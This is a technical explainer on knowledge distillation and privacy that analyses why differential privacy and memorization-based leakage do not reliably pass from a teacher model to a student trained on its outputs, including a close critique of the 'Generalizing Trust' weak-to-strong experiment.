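# Why privacy and other memorization-based properties do not reliably pass from a teacher model to a student trained on its outputs

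## Imitation training, memorization and the measures of leakage

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers use it mostly to get a small model that is cheaper to run than a large one and performs nearly as well. Some have also used it to protect privacy. For example, a hospital might train a teacher on patient records and release only a student trained on the teacher's outputs.

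Whether a student that copies a private teacher's outputs is also private depends on what "private" means, and the usual measures of privacy can give conflicting results for the same model.

In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) describe distillation as a form of data minimization, because the student learns only from the teacher's predictions and so should receive less private information. They add that distillation alone does not rigorously guarantee this.

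### How distillation works

In imitation training, engineers first train the teacher on a labelled dataset. They then run the teacher on a collection of inputs, the transfer set, and record its outputs. Finally, they train the student on those inputs paired with the recorded outputs. The transfer set may be the teacher's own training data, fresh data of the same kind, or unlabelled inputs.

A classifier's output is a probability for each class. The network computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class $i$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, put a temperature $T$ into that function:

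$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Hinton and colleagues give the example of a picture of a BMW, which a good model will rarely mistake for a garbage truck, but far more often than for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's logits are 8 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. At $T = 4$ they are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The order of the classes is the same, but at the lower temperature the two wrong classes contribute almost nothing to the student's training error, so training does little to correct the student's probabilities for them. At the higher temperature the student has to reproduce the resemblance between cars and trucks as well as the answer. The student trains at the same raised temperature as the teacher, then runs at $T = 1$ when it is used. Hinton and colleagues found it best to train on the true labels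 too, with a lower weight, when they are available.

In one of their experiments, the researchers distilled a network that recognizes handwritten digits, but first removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student's bias parameter for "3" was far too low as a result. After they corrected it, the student recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although it had not been trained on any. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. So a student can learn about something that was left out of the transfer set. But a digit class is a pattern shared by thousands of images, and the experiment does not show whether the trace of one patient's record can pass to a student in the same way.

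In soft distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's full probabilities. For a language model, these are the probabilities of each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, at every position in a text. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) do this at temperature 2 with a 12-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.4-billion-parameter student. Hard distillation uses only the answers or text that the teacher produces. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) have a teacher translate a large collection of sentences, then train the student on the translations as though people had written them. Both studies also train a baseline model of the student's size directly on the original data. Without this baseline, researchers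 could not tell whether a student leaks little because of distillation or because it is small.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token, so the training data changes as the student does, and the training corrects the student's own mistakes. In weak-to-strong training, a larger student learns from a smaller teacher's outputs, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Researchers use it to model people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In one weak-to-strong experiment, fairness and robustness passed to the student but privacy did not.

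In some of these arrangements the student has no contact with the private data, but in others it does. Borkar and colleagues use one dataset for everything, so their student receives the original text as input and only the training targets come from the teacher. Dankers and Raunak's student receives the original source sentences but not the original translations. Jagielski and colleagues, in the setting where only the teacher's data are sensitive, keep the teacher's and student's data separate. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they removed duplicates and gave 30,000 images to the teacher and 14,725 others to the student. If that student reveals something about the teacher's images, the information must have passed through the teacher's outputs, whereas a leak from Borkar and colleagues' student could also come from the original text it received as input.

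### Two senses of memorization

Counterfactual memorization compares what happens when an example is in the training set with what happens when it is not. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives the definition. For a training algorithm $A$, a dataset $S$ and its $i$-th example, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}\big(h(x_i) = y_i\big) - \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}\big(h(x_i) = y_i\big)$$

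Here $h$ is the trained model, and the probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the parameters' starting values. Suppose an ordinary photograph of a bus gets the right label in 98% of training runs that include it and 96% of runs that leave it out. Its score is 0.98 − 0.96 = 0.02, because the model can usually learn the label from other photographs of buses. If the figures for a bus painted to look like a whale are 95% and 15%, its score is 0.80. Feldman suggests calling a label memorized when the score exceeds a fixed constant such as 0.5. By that standard only the whale bus's label is memorized, although models trained on both photographs usually label both correctly.

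Memorization of this kind can be necessary for accuracy, so better training would not simply remove it. Feldman argues that natural data have a long tail, meaning that many rare types of example together make up a good part of the whole. When only one instance of a type appears in the training set, the algorithm cannot tell whether the type will turn up again, so it has to memorize all such instances to be accurate on the types that do. In a numerical example with 50,000 possible types and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are the only one of their type, and failing to fit them raises an algorithm's error by around 7 percentage points. An accurate teacher has therefore very probably memorized some of its data, disproportionately the unusual examples.

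Measuring the score directly, by retraining without each example in turn, would take millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) instead estimates it by training a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and then comparing, for every example, the models that included it with those that did not. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, 2,000 models were enough, and about 32% of the examples scored 0.3 or higher. Removing those examples lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size, which fits the long-tail account.

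*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the score can miss memorized near-duplicates. If two examples are nearly identical to each other but unlike anything else in the dataset, both will score low even if the model has memorized them, because the model can still learn from one when the other is left out of training.

For language models, the more common measure is extraction. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string extractable if the model produces it exactly when given the text that preceded it in the training data. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. The test uses greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token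 at each step. Borkar and colleagues use a common version that prompts the model with 50 tokens and requires an exact match on the next 50.

Extraction needs one model instead of thousands, which is why Carlini and colleagues prefer it for large models. The price is that it does not subtract what a model could have guessed. They checked this with GPT-2, an older model with different training data, and found that it completed about 6% of their test passages anyway, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. A model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%. The result also depends on how hard one looks. With 50 tokens of prompt, their largest model reproduced 33% of the test sequences, and with 450 tokens it reproduced 65%. (They had deliberately filled the test set with text that occurs many times in the training data, so neither figure is the share of all training text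 that the model would reproduce.)

*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) notes that a strict pass or fail test on greedy output can also miss text that a model is quite likely to emit. For example, a model might give 49 of the correct tokens in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99 each, and the remaining one 0.45, while an incorrect token in that position has 0.55. Greedy decoding always picks the incorrect token, so the test misses the passage, but ordinary sampling produces the whole passage in more than a quarter of attempts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) therefore uses the probability of the full continuation, which catches everything that the greedy test catches as well as passages like this one.

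Examples where counterfactual memorization and extraction give different results are easy to find. A licence notice that appears a thousand times in the training data is readily extractable, but its counterfactual score is close to zero because deleting one copy has almost no effect. The whale bus photograph has a counterfactual score of 0.80, but a classifier that outputs only labels cannot reproduce it. A student might therefore appear to have memorized little on one measure but not on the other.

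### Membership inference

Sometimes the mere presence of a person's record in a dataset is sensitive, as when every record comes from patients with one disease. Membership inference means using a model to determine whether a particular record was in its training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define it as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an example from the training set or a fresh one. The attacker can query the model and must decide which kind of example it is. With distillation, the attacker may have access only to the student while trying to determine whether an example was in the teacher's training set.

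The share of correct guesses is an obvious but poor score for an attack. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about any given user. They have the same average accuracy, even though the first exposes real people and the second is useless.

A real attack shows the same problem. Models usually have lower error, or loss, on examples they trained on, so an attacker can label every low-loss example a member of the training set. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, this attack was right 60% of the time, but nearly all of its success came from recognizing non-members. On the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time.

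For this reason, the recommended measure is the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the share of members that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging almost no non-members. Suppose there are 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. An attack with a true positive rate of 5% at a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 500 members and 10 non-members, so a flagged example has a 98% chance of being a member. An attack that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members has a higher average accuracy, but an example it flags has only a 60% chance of being a member. The low-loss attack identified no members when held to a false positive rate of 0.1%. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate has since become the usual measure, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025).

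The measure also suits what people want from privacy. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, discuss the defence that a technique compromises "just a few" participants, and observe that the outliers may be the people for whom privacy matters most. By Feldman's argument, a model is also most likely to memorize the outliers' data.

Carlini and colleagues' own attack, the likelihood ratio attack, resembles Feldman and Zhang's estimator. The attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with a given example and some without, and checks which group's losses on that example are closer to the target model's. At low false positive rates, this attack identified ten times as many training examples as earlier attacks did. Resistance to those earlier attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is private, and in general an attack may fail only because it was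 not good enough.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces the search for leaks with a limit that holds against every attack. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, state the standard definition. A randomized procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two adjacent datasets $d$ and $d'$ and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

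$$\Pr(M(d) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr(M(d') \in S) + \delta$$

Differential privacy guarantees that, for any two datasets that differ by one person's record, the probability of any outcome after training on one is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability after training on the other, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.1 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 7.4 when $\varepsilon = 2$. The allowance is the probability with which the stricter guarantee, the one without $\delta$, may fail, and Abadi and colleagues want it to be smaller than one divided by the number of records.

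Differential privacy directly limits membership inference. If the outcome in the inequality is that the attack answers "member" when given the trained model, the left side is the attack's true positive rate for that record, and the probability on the right is its false positive rate. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and a negligible $\delta$, any attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a true positive rate of at most 0.74%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is nearly 3,000, so the bound at the same false positive rate is above 100% and places practically no limit on the attack. Saying that a model has differential privacy therefore means little without the value of $\varepsilon$.

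Abadi and colleagues obtain the guarantee by changing how the model is trained. At each step they compute how far each example would push the model's parameters, scale down any push that exceeds a fixed size, and add random noise to the total. The noise can then hide the effect of any single record on the model. Anything computed later from the private model keeps the guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't use the training data again.

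The protection that differential privacy gives depends on what is chosen to count as one record. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) distinguishes example-level privacy, where adjacent datasets differ by one training example, from user-level privacy, where they differ by everything one person contributed. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for Google's one-billion-parameter language model of the same name, counting each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one record. Two copies of the same sequence count as two records, and a document could enter the training mixture up to seven times. Under the standard rule for groups, which multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the number of records, a short document with seven copies has a guarantee of only $\varepsilon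 = 14$, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 1.2 million, apart from the $\delta$ term.

In practice, VaultGemma did much better than that worst case. Its developers ran the extraction test on roughly a million training samples, with 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of continuation, and detected no memorization, even when they counted near matches. Every earlier non-private Gemma model they compared had shown some. But VaultGemma was less capable. It scored 11% on a test of trivia questions, compared with 40% for a non-private Gemma model of the same size, and its developers judged it as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. This gap explains much of distillation's appeal as a privacy measure, since the developer can train the teacher without privacy constraints and expect the data to be protected because the student trains only on the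 teacher's outputs.

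## The experiment in which fairness and robustness passed on and privacy did not

VaultGemma is less capable because its developers made it private. They could have avoided some of that loss if a small private teacher could pass its privacy on to a larger, more capable student. *Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun et al., 2025) tested whether privacy, fairness and two kinds of robustness pass from a small teacher to a larger student. It reports that fairness and robustness can improve from teacher to student but privacy does not. The privacy result is easy to misread because the experiment measured how much the student revealed of its own training data, not its teacher's.

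### Models, data and training

The main experiment used a teacher with 14 million parameters and a student with 410 million, both from the Pythia family of open language models. For each property, the researchers fine-tuned the teacher on a dataset with true labels. They then had it label a second dataset, which shared no examples with the first, and fine-tuned the student on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on true labels. They call this model the "strong ceiling" because it indicates the best that a model of the student's size can do.

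In the simplest version of the training, the student only imitates the teacher. In another version, the training also favours the student's own confident predictions:

$$\ell_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x), \hat f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $f_w$ is the teacher, $f_\theta$ is the student, and $\hat f_\theta(x)$ is the student's prediction turned into a definite label. With $\alpha = 0.2$, agreement with the teacher gets 80% of the weight and agreement with the student's own best guess gets 20%, so a confident student can predict a different label when the teacher is wrong. The researchers kept the maximum $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3 because students did worse at higher values. They could not use the extra term for privacy, because the models wrote free text instead of choosing a label.

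They measured fairness on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared how often a model predicts a high income for men and for women. If a model predicts one for 20% of men and 15% of women, the gap is 5 percentage points. To train a model for fairness, they added a penalty for covariance between a person's sex and the model's output.

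To test robustness to unfamiliar text, the researchers had the models judge the sentiment of sentences in altered styles, such as Shakespearean English. They trained for this property by adding random noise to the vectors that represent words. To test robustness to deliberate attack, they used AdvGLUE++, a collection of six language tasks with typos, substituted words and other changes chosen by attack algorithms to make models fail. They trained for this property by mixing the altered examples with clean ones.

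The privacy test used 10,000 emails picked at random from more than 600,000 written by Enron employees. Some contain phone numbers, credit card numbers or Social Security numbers. The researchers prompted a model with the beginning of an email and measured the share of tokens in its continuation that matched the real text. To make a model private, they trained it with the method of Abadi and colleagues.

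They tried three strategies for every property: no special training for it, special training for the teacher only, and special training for both models.

### What counted as passing on

Pawelczyk and colleagues say that a property shows the weak-to-strong trend when the student has more of it than the teacher, and the strong ceiling has more of it than the student. By this criterion, the results were:

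| Special training for the property | Fairness | Robustness to unfamiliar style | Robustness to attack | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teacher only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A student meets the criterion only if it does better than its teacher, which is more than inheritance requires. When only the teacher had fairness training, the student was fairer than it had been with an ordinary teacher. The table still lists "No" because the student was no fairer than its teacher. Robustness to attack followed the same pattern. Special training raised the teacher's accuracy on altered inputs from 71% to 78%, and the student's accuracy also rose, but not above the teacher's. Both properties therefore passed to the student in the ordinary sense.

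In another respect the criterion is too lenient. Both kinds of robustness showed the trend even when neither model had been trained for them. One explanation is that the student was a larger model and would have been more robust than the teacher anyway. This is simpler than the researchers' suggestion that some properties may transfer naturally, and this teacher had no special robustness to transfer. When only the teacher had special training, the clearest gain was on unfamiliar styles, where the teacher's accuracy was 72% and the student's was 75%. The student's size may also explain part of that gain.

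When both models were specially trained, the student also learned from its own fairness penalty or its own altered examples. None of the three strategies paired a specially trained student with an ordinary teacher, so we cannot tell how much of the student's improvement came from the teacher's labels. Specially training both models did work, however. It improved fairness and robustness to attack by up to 3 percentage points, which for fairness removed 60% of the gap, and it lowered accuracy on the task by no more than 1.5%.

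The pattern mostly held across model sizes. It also held for a student of 6.9 billion parameters when both models were specially trained. The main exception was robustness to attack, where the student no longer surpassed the teacher when the teacher had 70 million parameters.

In July 2026, the same team published a revised version of the study, *Generalizing Trust* (Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026), and reached the same conclusions about all four properties. They changed the question in the abstract from whether a stronger model can "inherit" trustworthiness to whether it can "enhance" it, which is closer to what the criterion tests.

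### The privacy numbers

| Private training | Teacher's extraction rate | Student's extraction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 18% | 45% |
| Teacher only | 14% | 44% |
| Both models | 14% | 26% |

Training the teacher privately lowered its rate of 18% by 4 points, but lowered the student's rate of 45% by only 1 point. Training the student privately as well lowered the student's rate by another 18 points, which still left it higher than the teacher's rate without private training. The student also did worse than the teacher on membership inference. Memory limits prevented private training of models larger than 410 million parameters, so the privacy result covers a narrower range of model sizes than the other results.

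Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because larger models, other things being equal, memorize more of their training data. This is plausible for Pythia, whose models share a similar design and pretraining data, but it does not always hold. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares teachers from three different families and does not find the expected increase in overfitting with size. It lists the amount of training data, the number of training steps and the architecture as other influences. A student can also be easier to attack than its teacher even when the student is smaller. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports ten comparisons in which an attack's accuracy differed significantly between teacher and student, and in seven of them the attack was less accurate against the teacher. In one such pair,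 the teacher had 8 billion parameters and the student 3 billion.

If size explains the Pythia result, privacy had no chance of meeting the criterion. The student had to be more private than the teacher, and the strong ceiling more private than the student. But the strong ceiling was no more private than the teacher, as the researchers point out. If the teacher's extraction rate were 14% and the strong ceiling's were 40%, a successful student would need a rate both below 14% and above 40%. Even a student that revealed nothing would fail, because the strong ceiling would be less private than the student. The "No" in every row of the privacy column is therefore weak evidence of what the student took from its teacher. The student's change from 45% to 44% when the teacher became private is more useful evidence.

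### Whose emails the student revealed

The researchers tested fairness and robustness on the same held-out examples for every model, but they tested privacy on training data, which differed between models. The scores for the teacher and the strong ceiling are for the emails in the first dataset. The student's score is for the emails in the second, which the teacher labelled but did not train on. So the teacher's 14% and the student's 44% measure the exposure of different sets of emails.

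Suppose one hospital trains a private teacher on its patients' records, and a second hospital uses this teacher to label its own patients' records and then trains a student on them. The teacher's private training limits what anyone can learn about the first hospital's patients. It does not protect the second hospital's patients, because the student trains directly on their records, with no limit on any record's influence and no added noise. We should therefore expect the student to reveal a lot about the second hospital's patients. Pawelczyk and colleagues expect this too, noting that the teacher's guarantee does not apply to the student's separate dataset.

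Training a student on labels from a private teacher does not protect the student's own training data, so a developer who wants that protection has to train the student privately too.

The researchers never scored the student on the teacher's emails, so the experiment does not show that the student leaked them. Differential privacy covers anything computed from the private teacher's outputs, so even when only the teacher was trained privately, the student inherited the teacher's guarantee for the first dataset. In the hospital example, "privacy did not pass on" would be true only for the second hospital's patients.

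A direct test would prompt the student with the beginnings of the teacher's emails and compare the results with those from a second student, whose teacher had trained on different emails. *Leaky Students* (2026) describes a test closer to this one. It uses a form of on-policy distillation in which the student never receives the reference answers as training input, so information about them can reach it only through the training signal. An attack could still detect which reference answers the training had used, in fifteen target models across three domains. When the student was trained privately, the attack performed close to chance. These results are a reason to test Pythia's student directly, but they don't show how it would have scored, because weak-to-strong training on a fixed set of labels is a different setup.

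### What the extraction rate measured

Carlini and colleagues' extraction test requires an exact match, whereas Pawelczyk and colleagues give partial credit for every matching token. If a model reproduces "Please call me at 555-0147 if you have any questions" correctly except for the phone number, partial credit gives it 90% (counting words for simplicity), even though it has revealed nothing private. An average of 45% over many emails could mean that the model reproduces 45% of the continuations perfectly and none of the rest, which would be a serious leak, or that it gets a little under half of every continuation right, which might not be a leak at all.

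Partial credit can be reasonable, since a copy with one changed comma still reveals the text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, set a tolerance for near matches, such as five edits in a 50-token passage. When they allowed near matches, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. A continuation with only 45% of its tokens in the right place would fall far outside such a tolerance.

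Business email contains a lot of text that a model can guess, such as greetings, signatures and message headers. A model can guess some personal details too. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) leaves out Enron's own email addresses because they follow the pattern of first name, full stop, last name, so a model can produce one from the owner's name without having memorized it.

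Researchers can find out how much of a score is guesswork by scoring a model that never trained on the text, as Carlini and colleagues did with GPT-2. Pawelczyk and colleagues don't report a score for a model that wasn't fine-tuned on the emails. The 410-million-parameter student scored 45% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would have added 5 points if the model had scored 40% beforehand, or 40 points if it had scored 5%.

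Even this comparison would be hard to interpret, because Pythia's pretraining data already contained Enron emails. *The Pile* (2021), which describes that data, lists them among its sources. An unmodified Pythia model may therefore complete an Enron email by guessing or by remembering it. Private fine-tuning cannot remove what the model memorized in pretraining, since its guarantee covers only what the model learns from the emails during fine-tuning. A cleaner experiment would use emails that neither model could have seen before, or add invented secrets to the emails.

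The student's 45% is even harder to explain as memorization of the second dataset. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that they trained the student on the beginnings of these emails paired with the teacher's continuations, then scored it against the real continuations, which were not among its training targets. The teacher could not have supplied the real continuations from its own fine-tuning either, because it had trained on other emails. The matching tokens must have come from predictable wording, from pretraining, or perhaps from emails that quote one another. All of these would favour a larger model, so the student's higher score may have little to do with what it memorized during fine-tuning.

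The fall from 44% to 26% is also ambiguous. Noise in the student's training may have kept it from memorizing the emails, or may have made it worse at writing plausible business email in general, and either would lower the count of matching tokens. The membership inference result helps a little, since predictable wording occurs in members and non-members alike. The result makes it more likely that the student leaked information about its own training set, but it isn't evidence about the teacher's training set.

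*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) supports the view that private fine-tuning reduces leaks without eliminating them. Of the several defences it compares, differential privacy gives the largest and most consistent reduction in leaked personal information. No method stopped the leaks entirely in its tests on hospital discharge summaries, which used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

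### Later evidence on what passes

More recent studies have found that teachers can pass on good behaviour, though less dependably than the fairness column might suggest. Ye (2025), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, reports that strong students gained from weak teachers in all three areas. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that weak-to-strong training sometimes fails when some groups are scarce in the data and a model can therefore learn misleading associations with group membership. The Adult result comes from a single dataset with a penalty designed for the purpose, and may not carry over when the teacher's labels or the transfer set are skewed.

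Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, study the more common case of a small student and a large teacher. They note that a student can match its teacher in predicting text and still differ substantially in truthfulness or ethical judgement. One likely reason is that the transfer set contains few examples where these qualities matter, so the student is rarely trained to imitate them. A small student may also use its limited capacity for the more common patterns. They train the student further on pairs of good and bad answers, with a constraint that keeps the rest of its behaviour close to what it was. For students of GPT-2, this improved their measure of ethical judgement by 5% to 9% and their measure of truthfulness by 2% to 5%, while text prediction worsened by at most 1.6%.

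*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found the reverse of the Pythia experiment's results for privacy and fairness. It compares ordinary instruction-tuned models with models distilled from a reasoning teacher, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The distilled models agreed with stereotypes more often, at 10.5% against 4.9% on neutral prompts, but they leaked less private information. When the prompt contained three examples that encouraged disclosure, they leaked it 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the instruction-tuned models. They also refused such requests more often. "Privacy" here means how a model responds when someone asks it for private information. A student can imitate those responses because they appear in the teacher's outputs, but a model that has learned to refuse may still have memorized the information.

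## How to tell a property of behaviour from a property tied to training data

Anyone can find out whether a model refuses to disclose private information by asking it. To find out whether it reproduces its training data, a tester also needs the data, and to find out whether it has differential privacy, the tester needs to know how its developers trained it. Tests of the model alone can also measure accuracy and fairness. This suggests a partial explanation for why these properties might pass from teacher to student when privacy does not, since imitation copies behaviour and privacy is not purely a matter of behaviour. The explanation is only partial because leaking training data is also a behaviour.

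### Three kinds of property

A behavioural property, $P(f)$, depends only on the function $f$ that a model computes and on a test distribution. Accuracy is the simplest case. If $\mu$ is the distribution of test examples,

$$P_{\text{acc}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

Pawelczyk and colleagues measured the fairness gap as $|\Pr(f(x)=1 \mid a=1) - \Pr(f(x)=1 \mid a=0)|$, where $a$ marks the group. A gap of zero is called demographic parity. Robustness is accuracy on altered inputs. None of these definitions refers to training data, so two models that compute the same function have the same accuracy, fairness gap and robustness, however they were trained.

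A data-relative property, $R(f,D)$, belongs to a model together with a dataset. Write each passage in $D$ as a beginning $p$ and a continuation $s$. The extraction rate is then

$$R_{\text{ext}}(f,D) = \text{the share of passages } (p,s) \text{ in } D \text{ for which } f(p)=s$$

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo et al., 2025) distinguishes completion from extraction. A model completes a passage if it produces the continuation when given the beginning. The passage is extractable only if it was also in the training data. The researchers trained language models from scratch, collected 50-token passages that the models completed exactly, deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Some of these had near-duplicates elsewhere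 in the data, and others followed a pattern the model could work out, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Two models can therefore complete a passage identically even though it is extractable only from the one that was trained on it.

A procedure property, $Q(A)$, is a property of a training procedure $A$, which turns datasets into models. Differential privacy is the main example. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic*, point out that standard tools for checking programs examine one run at a time, whereas differential privacy compares two runs of the same program on adjacent datasets. They transform the program into one that simulates both runs, then check the new program. A trained model comes from only one of the two runs that the definition compares.

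Counterfactual memorization, which *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) extends from classifiers to language models, also compares training runs with and without an example. The score depends on both the dataset and the training procedure, and is not a property of any single model. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that across 400 models, the texts with high scores tended to be unconventional, such as text in capitals, tables and multilingual passages. It also notes the resemblance to differential privacy. But the score measures only how much, on average, training on an example changes the model's performance on it, so a low score does not guarantee differential privacy, which limits the effect of any record on any outcome for every possible dataset.

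### One function from two training sets

A very small language model shows that behaviour does not determine the other two kinds of property. The model takes the last word of a prompt and outputs the word that most often followed it in the training data. If no word followed it, the model stops. Training breaks ties at random. Two hospitals each train such a model on three records.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
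|---|---|---|
| Ana's record | Ana has asthma | Ana has diabetes |
| Ben's record | Ben has asthma | Ben has asthma |
| Cal's record | Cal has asthma | Cal has asthma |
| Model's completion of "Ana has" | asthma | asthma |
| Records the model completes correctly | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Counterfactual memorization of Ben's diagnosis | 0 | 0.5 |

The two hospitals' models compute the same function. Each writes "has" after a name, writes "asthma" after "has", and stops after anything else. No test of behaviour can distinguish them, but their extraction rates differ because the completion "Ana has asthma" is a training record at Hospital A and is false at Hospital B.

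The memorization scores also differ. Without Ben's record, Hospital A still has two cases of asthma and its model still gives the right diagnosis, so its score is 0. Hospital B is left with one case of asthma and one of diabetes, so only half of training runs produce a model that diagnoses asthma, and its score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The function doesn't determine differential privacy either. If Ben's diagnosis at Hospital B changed to diabetes, the model would certainly write "diabetes" after "has". The probability of getting a model that writes "asthma" would fall from 1 to 0, which violates differential privacy for every finite $\varepsilon$ and every $\delta$ below 1. But a procedure that ignored the records and always produced the function in the table would be perfectly private, with $\varepsilon = 0$.

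*Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with a computation that outputs "John, HIV+". The output reveals nothing about John's medical record if the computation prints that line whatever the records contain. In the reverse example, a hospital releases its records after removing those of all HIV-positive patients. Eve knows that John was a patient there, sees that his record is missing and concludes that he is HIV-positive.

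*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that training on different data can produce almost exactly the same large neural network. Training changes a network in small steps, each of which averages the effects of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average effect. A developer could therefore take the log of a training run, replace every batch that contains a certain person's record, and present a training history without that person that leads to almost exactly the same network. The paper concludes that an auditor cannot confirm by inspecting the network that a developer has removed someone's data, and has to inspect the procedure instead.

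Later work accepts that this is possible but finds it hard to do in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) proves that different batches can have exactly the same effect on a one-layer network if the batches may contain any numbers, and leaves open whether this is possible with tighter restrictions on the data. In *The Measure of Deception* (2025), Dixit, Hui and Saab calculate the volume of data points whose effect matches that of a given point to within a tolerance $t$. Their general result is that, as $t$ decreases, this volume shrinks in proportion to $t^{(d-r)/2}$ or faster, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. With $t = 0.01$ and $d - r = 100$, that is a factor of $10^{-100}$. Substitutes this rare would look odd, which may help an auditor catch a developer who uses them.

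Rarity matters less when the question is whether a model's behaviour determines its training data. One pair of different datasets that produce the same function is enough to show that it doesn't. The two networks also need only give the same outputs, which is easier than having the same parameters.

### What an attacker can learn from queries

An attacker who can only query a model sees only its behaviour. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an attack that needs only the text a language model writes. The attack gives the model the beginning of a document, samples several continuations, and measures how much they overlap with the real one. High overlap suggests that the document was in the training data.

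If a student's output probabilities match its teacher's on every possible input, an attacker can learn exactly as much from querying the student as from querying the teacher. Therefore $R(f_S, D_T) = R(f_T, D_T)$, where $D_T$ is the teacher's training data. For example, if the teacher reproduces 3% of its training passages, the student reproduces the same 3%, even if it never trained on any of them.

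Leaking training data is a form of behaviour. Once we fix the dataset, the extraction rate is a model's accuracy on a test in which the questions are the beginnings of training passages and the correct answers are their continuations. We therefore can't explain why privacy fails to pass from teacher to student by saying that leakage isn't behaviour.

The objection is also compatible with the example of the two hospitals. There the function stayed the same and the data changed, whereas a comparison of teacher and student on $D_T$ keeps the data the same. An attacker who queries either hospital's model will conclude that Ana has asthma. The model's behaviour determines what the attacker concludes, and the training data determine whether the conclusion discloses Ana's record. (An attacker who has the student's parameters might learn more, and the argument from identical outputs does not cover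 that case.)

If a perfect copy of the teacher inherits its leakage, any difference in how privacy and accuracy pass to a student must come from the data that distillation adds, the ways real copies are imperfect, or what a privacy claim means.

### The student's own data

Distillation adds a new dataset, the transfer set $D_S$, which the teacher's privacy guarantee does not cover.

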